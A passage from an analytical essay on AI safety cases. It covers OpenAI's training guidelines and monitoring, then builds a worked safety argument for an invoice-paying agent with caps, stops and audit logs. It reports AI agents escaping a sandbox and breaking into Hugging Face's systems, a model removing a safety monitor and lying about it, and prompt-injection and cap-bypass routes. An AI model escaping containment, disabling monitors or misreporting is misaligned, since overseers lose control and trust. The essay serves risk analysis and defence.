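Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety arguments into fixed rules, while Lee and colleagues want a library of reusable patterns. Patterns are less rigid than rules, and they can help a company that has never written a safety case. But a shared pattern, like a shared scenario catalogue, can leave many companies with the same gap.

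### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results, so a poorly designed grader can train the model to cheat. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

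According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The early proposals had the opposite gap because they concentrated on deployment. UL 4600 calls for one case that covers the whole life of the product.

The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for faults that reward cheating. Graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. OpenAI also stores records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

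The operational part takes the danger of self-deception seriously. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes several checks:

- Another member of staff writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
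- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new finding, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect at once.

The dissent report is essentially a place to record defeaters, and the vetoes let one unconvinced executive stop a run. Open hazards on the Nimrod had no such consequences. The last item is also a strong form of field feedback, since a doubtful safety case stops the work instead of just prompting a revision.

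OpenAI wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. This measure comes close to a safety performance indicator, while the automatic pause is only a runtime alarm. Tracking test recognition gives developers a metric, a threshold and an obvious claim to go with them, that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere.

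The treatment of unknowns is less clear. The guidelines include a heading on whether the list of remaining risks is complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of risks omits whatever its writers didn't think of. He doubts that all the measures together would be a sufficient case for a very intelligent system, but he considers them far better than current practice.

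### What is in use, and who checks it

OpenAI's statements leave some doubt about how far it has got with safety cases. In mid-September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said the company now wrote explicit safety cases before major reinforcement-learning runs, as reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Two weeks later, the guidelines described safety cases as something to aim for. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the "new processes" the company had introduced.

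These statements are compatible if OpenAI writes such documents but doesn't yet consider them good enough. Outsiders can't tell whether this is so, because OpenAI has apparently published guidelines and descriptions of its process but no completed safety case. The scope has at least widened to include research, internal use and release to customers, according to the November account, and a model must have a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

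Most of the reviewers work for OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November account says only that the advisory group "may" review a decision.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessment to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company and assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These would make good supporting claims in a safety case, and it helps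 that outsiders will try to refute them.

Transluce will see documentation from the safety cases, but its first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments, but points out that Altman had promised access like an employee's and that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. UL 4600's independent assessor has nearly the opposite role, auditing the whole case for completeness, and a company would ideally have both kinds of assessor.

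### Other developers and shared thresholds

Other developers have made similar promises. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which required the company to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. High-risk decisions went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. As with OpenAI, the decision-makers belonged to the organisation that wanted to release the model, or to a body connected with it.

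Competition gives each developer a reason to lower its own safety requirements. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. The next day, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce them. OpenAI asks developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each capability threshold, and it wants the standards to allow different technical approaches. The post doesn't mention safety cases, but it outlines a goal-based standard, and a safety case would be the natural way to meet it. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the main criterion to be whether people can monitor the model.

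OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The idea comes from a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures for the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68.

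Pachocki concedes that laboratories use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Outsiders can't check the published figures because they come from OpenAI's private code. A larger problem for agents is that perplexity describes only the model. If the invoice company raises its agent's daily payment limit from 30,000 to 300,000 euros, the possible loss grows tenfold but the perplexity stays the same. A perplexity threshold can help decide when a developer should give the public a new safety argument, but that argument must still cover what the agent can reach.

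The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal, but Mowshowitz says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and reached solutions to the test (Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*). OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why it "should not rely on sandboxing alone".

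A catalogue of test scenarios could easily have included the entry "an agent tries to reach the internet", but testers who tried only the known routes would probably have recorded a pass, because the agents used a previously unknown weakness. That pass might even have increased confidence in the isolation. The testers would have had a better chance of finding the weakness if they had let a strong model look for its own routes, as OpenAI now does continuously.

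A safety case for a test of hacking skills would have needed an argument that the test couldn't harm anyone outside the test environment. The obvious argument was that the agents couldn't get out. A reviewer could have asked what would prevent harm if they did, even without knowing of a particular weakness. If the case included no further safeguard, the reviewer could have seen that gap in the document.

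Some invented numbers show why the question matters. If isolation holds in 99% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 100 runs is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

If a monitor independently stops nine escapes out of ten before they do harm, the chance of a harmful escape in 100 runs falls to about 10%.

In hindsight, it is clear which assumption failed, but a safety case written in June 2026 would have contained dozens of others that looked equally harmless. It might have described the isolation as standard practice, and a busy reviewer might have accepted that. The argued case would have made the right question easier to ask, but nobody can show that anyone would have asked it.

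OpenAI's own test of its new monitoring also relies on hindsight, because the developers built the system after the incident and knew what they were looking for. The system looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then examine that model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the July records through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Because the test used recorded activity, the agents also couldn't react to being watched.

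The escape of 20 September is better evidence because it happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. A model in training got past the network restrictions through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Isolation had failed again, despite OpenAI's work to strengthen it since July, but this time a second layer of protection detected the escape. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It has not made public whether the run in which the model escaped had a safety case, or what any such case included about an escape.

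One success doesn't show that the two layers are independent. A model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to defeat the monitor. The Vanguard USA mentions that OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. A good safety case for such a model would have to argue that the agent can't reach its monitor. OpenAI's emergency stop is a step in this direction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project to shut itself down. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the stop takes effect within 35 seconds.

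The time limits also need an argument. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a first sign of trouble, and to pause the activity if staff couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about 20% more computing power for the activity it covers. An hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to reach their target. The invoice agent could spend its whole daily limit in a few minutes, so the same monitoring would mostly detect losses after they had happened.

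## A safety argument for an invoice-paying agent

The templates published so far leave the invoice company to write most of its safety case itself. The argument below shows one way it could do so, using invented figures for the company. A real case would be much longer. For brevity, this one covers only the company's American branch, which receives about 40 invoices per working day, most for a few hundred dollars.

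### The top claim and the operating conditions

Nobody can test whether the agent is "acceptably safe" until the company defines the term. The finance director, who has to answer for any losses, might decide it means that, for the next six months and under stated conditions, unnoticed losses never exceed $20,000 and at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong.

The two halves need different evidence. A payment limit can guarantee the $20,000 cap but provides little evidence about the error rate, since the agent could send a wrong payment of $50 every hour without coming near the limit. The company must renew its case when the six-month term ends, probably around when a new model arrives.

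The stated conditions are the agent's operational design domain:

| | Permitted | Left to the clerk or ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, search the supplier register, order a payment, send the clerk a question | A shell (which runs any command on the computer), a web browser, free use of email, changes to the register |
| Data | Invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes from the last 90 days | Older messages, customer data, payroll |
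| Counterparties | Suppliers whose bank details a clerk has confirmed by telephone | New suppliers, and any whose bank details changed in the last 30 days |
| Amounts | Up to $2,000 per payment and $20,000 per day | Anything larger |

Each entry in the right-hand column needs a mechanism to enforce it. An agent told to ignore messages older than 90 days may still read one unless the mailbox tool never returns them. Authorities in Singapore and China, among others, recommend giving an agent no more access than its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. China's industry ministry also advises companies against running agents with administrator rights.

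Four claims support the top claim:

1. The company controls the hazards it knows about.
2. The agent's authority limits the harm it can do.
3. Unfamiliar situations come to somebody's or some program's attention, and end in a safe stop, a reversal or a handover to the clerk.
4. All this stays true as the model, the tools and the use change.

### Known hazards

The company's hazard log might contain duplicate bills, forged bank details, wrong amounts, invoices for goods that never arrived, and instructions to the agent hidden in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) warns that agents inherit their vulnerability to prompt injection from the language models inside them. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly published this guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

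Each hazard in the log should be listed with a control and the test results that support it. Such results already exist, at least for similar tasks. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a wallet and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom charged more than the listed price or demanded payment twice. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors.

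Other models did much worse. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such demands it faced, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family, paid all nine, so the company has to test the exact model it will use. It should also treat the score of 79 out of 80 with some caution, because each model attempted each task only once and the budgets in the published examples were a few cents. BlockRun, whose staff wrote the benchmark, also runs the service that supplied the models. By the benchmark's own interval, a model with this score might pass only 93% of such tasks.

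*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task closer to the company's work, in which a program reviews 60 unfamiliar invoices and flags those a person should check. The score is a weighted average of four measures: correct decisions (30%), the share of faulty invoices flagged (30%), the type of fault (20%) and the explanation (20%). This average can hide dangerous errors. If 30 of the 60 invoices were faulty and the program missed six of them, it could still score 0.91. The company should set a separate pass mark for missed faults, because those are the errors that cost it money.

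The hardest hazard to control is a forged invoice that looks ordinary. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a checking program that tries to distinguish what the user asked for from what an attacker has planted. In one example, a user asks the agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it. The checker allows a payment of 156.90 euros to the account given in the bill, because the file contains no commands and the details match. This is the right decision if the bill is genuine, but a well-made forgery would presumably pass too. The agent can't tell from the invoice alone whether the account belongs to the supplier, so the control has to use information from elsewhere, such as the register.

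### Limits on the agent's authority

Permission tests show whether software refuses the payments it should refuse. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models, with and without a fixed check before each payment. People had written the attacks during a public contest to trick a payment agent. The check examined 25,640 transfers and refused 187. Of those, 148 would have gone to a forbidden recipient, or about one in every 173 transfers examined. Another 25,370 payments went through, so the check wasn't simply blocking everything.

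Uchibeke works for the company behind the contest and the check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), an earlier account of the contest, reports that about three quarters of the attempts succeeded under a loose policy and none succeeded under the strictest. But the strictest policy had a spending limit of $0, so that result mostly confirms that an agent can't lose money it has no authority to spend. The later benchmark is more useful to the invoice company because its agent must be able to make payments.

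A cap alone may hardly reduce average losses. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated a customer-service agent that could give refunds, in five scenarios:

| Control | Authority left to the agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| Authority rationed by risk, generous | 77% | $147 |
| Authority rationed by risk, strict | 20% | $13 |

Rationing authority by risk halved the loss compared with the fixed cap, while giving the agent about the same amount of authority. The result comes from only five simulated scenarios, but it makes sense because a cap stops large errors and lets small ones through. For the invoice agent, restricting payments to registered accounts probably reduces the average loss more than the cap does, but the company needs the cap to limit the worst-case loss.

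### How the $20,000 bound works

Suppose software outside the model enforces both caps. Whenever the daily cap resets, staff compare every payment since the last reset with the bank statement and with independent proof of what the company owed and to whom. The agent can't pay anything more until they have finished. Any bad payment that nobody has noticed must then be among the payments since the last reset, which total at most $20,000. If the agent can do no other harm,

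undetected loss ≤ daily cap = $20,000

This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. Unlike any conclusion based on test results, it holds even if a fraudster controls everything the model does, or if the model behaved well in tests only because it recognised that it was being tested.

With a cap of $2,000 per payment, a fraudster needs at least ten payments to take the full $20,000, so there are more chances for an alarm to go off or a clerk to notice. The formula doesn't include this cap.

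The bound covers only undetected loss. Noticing that $20,000 has gone doesn't bring it back, and if staff restart the agent without finding the cause, it can lose another $20,000 the next day. Small changes to the arrangement also raise the figure:

| Arrangement | Possible undetected loss |
|---|---|
| Staff check at every reset, and the agent waits for them | $20,000 |
| Software stops the agent only after the total has passed the cap | $22,000 |
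| The cap resets at midnight, but staff check at 9 a.m. | $40,000 |
| Nobody checks between Friday's reset and Monday's | $60,000 |
| The check overlooks a false account for 40 working days | $800,000 |

The $22,000 arises because the last payment can start just below the cap and add another $2,000. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes this kind of monitor, which totals an agent's usage after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit. Overshooting is hard to avoid when the limit is on language model usage, since nobody knows exactly how much text a call will consume until it ends. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, proposes reserving an upper estimate before each call, but its guarantee holds only if that estimate is high enough. Overshooting is easier to prevent with payments, because the tool has the exact amount beforehand and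 can refuse an order that would break the cap.

### Caps in real payment products

The company could issue the agent a payment card with built-in limits, but it would have to check how those limits work. According to Stripe's *Spending controls*, daily limits start at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York, so staff would have to do their checks then. Stripe also adds up spending only on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. If the agent could send $2,000 every second, it might spend another $60,000 during that delay. A payment tool that waits a minute between payments would prevent this.

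Lithic's *Spend Limits* describes daily limits that count spending over the previous 24 hours. With these limits, the $20,000 bound holds whatever fixed hour the daily check runs at, provided the agent still waits for the result. But the limits can't block a charge that a merchant posts without first requesting authorisation. An ordinary bank transfer doesn't have this problem, because the money moves only when the company sends it.

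Caps can also fail without anyone noticing. From 8 January 2026, a fault at the payment firm Equals Money switched off a card's spending limits whenever somebody suspended the card. A customer who suspended a card because something looked wrong would therefore have removed another safeguard. The firm had to restore the limits and check whether any spending had exceeded them.

The strongest reason to doubt the claim about authority is therefore that a cap may exist only in a document or on a settings page. In *Bounded Loops*, a paper about limits on agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found six places in their own work where they had declared a limit that nothing enforced. The company should try to exceed each cap. It could order a payment of $2,001, an eleventh payment of $2,000 on the same day, and two simultaneous payments that are allowed separately but not together. These tests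 take minutes, so the company can repeat them after every change.

### What a shell or an email account does to the bound

*Prediction Arena* (2026) shows that people can run agents within narrow limits. In this benchmark, AI models trade on prediction markets, each with an isolated account that starts with $10,000. The agents have no shell or file access and can't move money to outside accounts. The software around them rejects calls to any tool that isn't on an approved list.

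If the invoice agent had a shell, the caps might no longer apply. It could search the computer for the payment tool's bank password and then order transfers directly. The possible loss would rise from $20,000 to the whole balance, unless the bank enforced a limit. The agent could also change the records that staff check each day, so they might not notice the transfers. A cap at the bank would be much harder for the agent to bypass than a cap in a program on the same computer.

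If the agent can send email freely, losses can exceed the bound even if the payment tool works perfectly. Suppose a forged message persuades the agent to tell 50 customers that the company has a new bank account. If each of them pays a $3,000 bill into it, $150,000 is lost. None of that money passes through the payment tool, and to anyone checking the company's bank statement, the 50 customers only seem to be late. In SafeAudit's invoice case, the agent also did harm without making a payment, by copying a possibly fraudulent payment link into a reply.

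The agent in this example can therefore write only to the clerk, on a form with fixed fields. The bound does not cover some harms, such as late fees or trouble for a supplier waiting for payment. The company would need separate claims for these.

### Stopping, reversing and handing over

A safe stop leaves no payment in an unknown state. The software can end a run before any payment, cancel a pending payment, or hand the invoice to the clerk with a note of what the agent found. All three depend on first detecting that the situation is unusual.

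The model's reported uncertainty is useful but unreliable, since a model that misreads an email may still report high confidence. Fixed rules can supplement it, for example by stopping a run if the amount is more than twice the supplier's usual bill, or if the agent has made 12 tool calls without reaching a decision. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The plan lists each step's cost, the permissions it needs and whether it can be undone. Nine rules then check for problems such as irreversible actions, exceeded budgets and steps triggered by untrusted input. An open-ended agent can't always supply a full plan, because its next step may depend on an email it hasn't read yet, but the software can always check the last step, the payment order.

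The company could also have a second model approve each payment. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a payment needs approval from both the fixed check and the second model, the model can't let through anything the fixed check refuses, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. It can only hold up more payments, some of them legitimate, which takes up the clerk's time.

Singapore's governance framework for agents recommends human approval at significant points, including before irreversible actions. Since most payments are hard to reverse, the clerk would have to approve nearly all 40 invoices a day and would probably soon stop reading them. A better option is to make the payments reversible for a few hours. The payment tool can collect orders during the day and release them at 4 p.m., so anybody who notices a mistake before then can cancel the order.

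Cancelling is harder with payment cards. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that a card's status no longer matters once a payment has been approved. The merchant usually collects the money within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental firms can take up to 31 days. The clerk can't stop a payment approved at 11 by switching off the card at noon.

Stopping the agent is most dangerous just after it has ordered a payment and before it has recorded the order, because it may pay again when it restarts. The payment tool can prevent this by assigning each invoice a key and refusing a second payment with the same key. In a stop-and-recover trial, testers interrupt the agent after each step, restart it and count the payments. Eight steps and 20 invoices require 160 trials, which a computer can run overnight.

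The parts for such a trial exist. *Agent Contracts* describes an outside monitor that halts an agent without its cooperation, and Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of the agent's budget so that even a forced stop leaves a written handover. Singapore's media authority recommends running the stop mechanism separately from the agent so the agent can't tamper with it. But published trials with payment agents seem rare, so the company would have to produce this evidence itself.

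Even a perfect stop mechanism can't prevent a fraud that looks routine, because nothing triggers it. The company can get a rough measure of this risk by asking an outsider to slip 50 unusual invoices into the mailbox over a month. If the agent or the rules catch 45, the true detection rate for such invoices is probably between 79% and 96%. The test covers only oddities that the outsider could imagine, so the company has to rely on its caps and daily checks for the rest.

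### Keeping the case true

The safety case covers one model, one set of tools and one way of using them, and any of these can change without anyone updating the case. Because the supplier may replace the model without notice, the payment tool should record the model version with each payment. If the version changes, the tool should hold all payments until the agent has passed its tests again. This works only if the supplier reports the version truthfully and gives every changed model a new version name.

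Suppliers publish some evidence about their models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its agents run in isolated environments with network access off by default. This is useful evidence about security, but not about whether the model will pay a duplicate invoice. The contrast between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 suggests that even results for a closely related model are a poor substitute for the company's own tests.

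Outdated instructions can do as much harm as a new model. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent has to validate a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. It looks up the company's payment procedure, last updated in January 2024, finds that the amount is below a $50,000 threshold, and follows the standard process. This is an error because the procedure is out of date, but the agent has no way to know that. The invoice company could put an expiry date on every procedure its agent uses and have the tool refuse expired ones.

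The way the company uses the agent also changes. If a manager raises the daily cap to $60,000 to clear a backlog in December, the bound rises to $60,000 too, even if nobody updates the safety case. The company should let only the finance director change the cap and should record each change in the log.

Reliable logs are available today. Bhardwaj and colleagues use one in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If somebody later alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, and an outsider can check for this using only the files. The agent's three indicators can be based on such a log and the bank statement.

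However, checks based on an intact log can still be worthless. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe checks that pass because the thing they should examine is missing. They found 47 of these in their own catalogue of automated tasks, in code that had already passed review. The invoice company would have such a check if its dashboard showed "no blocked payments this month" because the payment tool had stopped writing to the log. Other checks pass because the program being checked supplied the answer, as when staff compare a payment with the amount the agent wrote down instead of the amount on the purchase order.

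This is probably the most serious threat to the claim that the case stays true, since the company would rely on these checks to detect changes. A simple precaution is to order a forbidden payment every week and see whether the alarm goes off.

### The weak point that the claims share

Most of the four claims depend on the supplier register, so they are not separate layers of protection. If a fraudster gets the clerk to enter a false account there, the agent will start paying into it once the 30 days are over. Those payments will still match the purchase order and the delivery note, because the bill is real and the goods did arrive.

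The register is therefore a single point of failure. If staff also use it for their daily check, they won't notice the fraud until the supplier complains, perhaps two months later. By then, the loss could reach $800,000 in the worst case.

The company can reduce this risk by having two people approve every change to the register, one of whom calls the supplier on a number from an old contract. For the $20,000 bound to hold, the daily check also needs proof that the money reached the right firm, such as a confirmation from the supplier. Getting 40 confirmations a day is tedious, so the company may ask only suppliers whose details changed in the past year. It should then state in the safety case that the bound depends on the other register entries being correct.

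### The evidence, and who reviews it

| Evidence | Mainly supports | Can the company get it today? | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario results | Control of known hazards | Yes. Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on payments. | A forged invoice looks ordinary. |
| Permission tests | Limits on authority | Yes. Uchibeke tested a fixed check on 25,640 transfers. | Nothing enforces a declared cap. |
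| Stop-and-recover trials | Safe handling of the unfamiliar | Partly. *Agent Contracts* describes a monitor, but the company has to run the trials. | A fraud looks like routine, so nothing stops. |
| Logs | Daily checks, and noticing change | Yes. Bhardwaj and colleagues released a log that outsiders can verify. | A check passes because the log is empty. |
| Supplier evidence about the model | Validity after a change of model | Partly. Lee and colleagues warn of updates without notice. | The evidence is about another version or another task. |
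| Independent review | The whole argument | Yes, but Yu and colleagues still found it mostly manual work. | The reviewer checks the documents and never tries the agent. |

An independent reviewer would probably find the most faults by examining the connections between the rows, such as the register, which are hard for the people who built the system to see. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' project, AI agents that hadn't written the code audited a release and found three checks that relied on answers from the thing being checked. The checks' authors had missed all three faults. The company could use a model in the same way to look for faults and leave the verdict to a person.

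The review needn't be long. Habli and colleagues note that people expect a more detailed safety case when a system is more critical and novel. The invoice agent is novel, but with a bound of $20,000 it isn't very critical. It would be reasonable to give an auditor a few days and permission to try to make the agent lose money.

### Three assessments of the same job

With a catalogue alone, the company would run its 500 test invoices and connect the agent if it passed. Running the tests is cheap. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, the average model cost of answering a research question ranged from 1.5 cents for GPT-6 Luna to $2.20 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, running 500 invoices once would cost between $7.50 and $1,100, and running each one thirty times would cost between $225 and $33,000. An invoice probably takes less work than a research question, so the runs may cost less. Writing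 the tests would cost extra.

For this money, the company gets evidence that the agent is competent, but no limit on the loss if it meets a situation the tests didn't cover. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects to relying on tests alone for much the same reason as Koopman, and cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. That result shows that those agents were unsafe, but not whether a pass would have proved them safe.

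Bhardwaj and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They damaged finished work in 209 ways, and their repaired checks caught every case. When they tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the new cases. An agent that the company has repaired until it passes all 500 invoices could do similarly badly on new ones.

The full argument adds the caps, the trials, the daily checks and the review to the catalogue. Most of its cost is people's time, and there seem to be no published figures for a case this small. If an engineer needed 15 days and a reviewer five, at $800 a day, the case would cost $16,000. Half an hour of checking per working day, at $40 an hour, would add $5,000 a year. In return, the company gets a bound on its losses that holds even if the model fails completely, as long as the caps, the register and the daily checks work.

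In the fixed-workflow version, the code contains only five branches, so listing them makes up most of the safety argument. Real systems also divide the job into fixed steps. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes separate steps for capturing an invoice, finding duplicates, checking it against purchase orders and contracts, paying it, and reconciling the supplier's account. In *Banking Done Right* (2025), a digital bank's payment program extracts five fields, such as the recipient and the amount. Fixed rules then check them, and the program asks the customer about anything missing or unclear.

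The workflow still needs a scenario catalogue for reading invoices, because the model may misread them, and for finding near-duplicates, because the results depend on how similar two invoices must be to count as the same. Test cases are easy to produce. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) used 1,980 artificial cases of invoice reconciliation, half of them with images, though it tested them on models that are now old. The workflow also needs the caps and a trustworthy register. But its safety argument could fit on a few pages, because it doesn't have to cover what the program might choose to do next.

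| | Agent with a catalogue alone | Agent with the full argument | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible undetected loss | The whole balance | $20,000, if the conditions hold | $20,000, with the same caps and checks |
| Main gap | Anything outside the tests | Dependence on the register and the daily check | Misread invoices, and the same dependence |
| Main cost | Writing and running tests | Perhaps $16,000, plus daily checks | The clerk's time for odd invoices, plus daily checks |

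The workflow sends more invoices to the clerk than the agent would. If the workflow passes on eight of the 40 invoices a day, the agent would pass on only two, and each takes the clerk ten minutes, then the agent saves an hour a day, or about $10,000 a year. That is less than its safety case costs in the first year, so the American branch should choose the workflow. A company with ten times as many invoices would save $100,000 a year, and its safety case might cost hardly more. But it would also need a daily cap of about $200,000, so it would have to be able to survive losing that much before anyone noticed.
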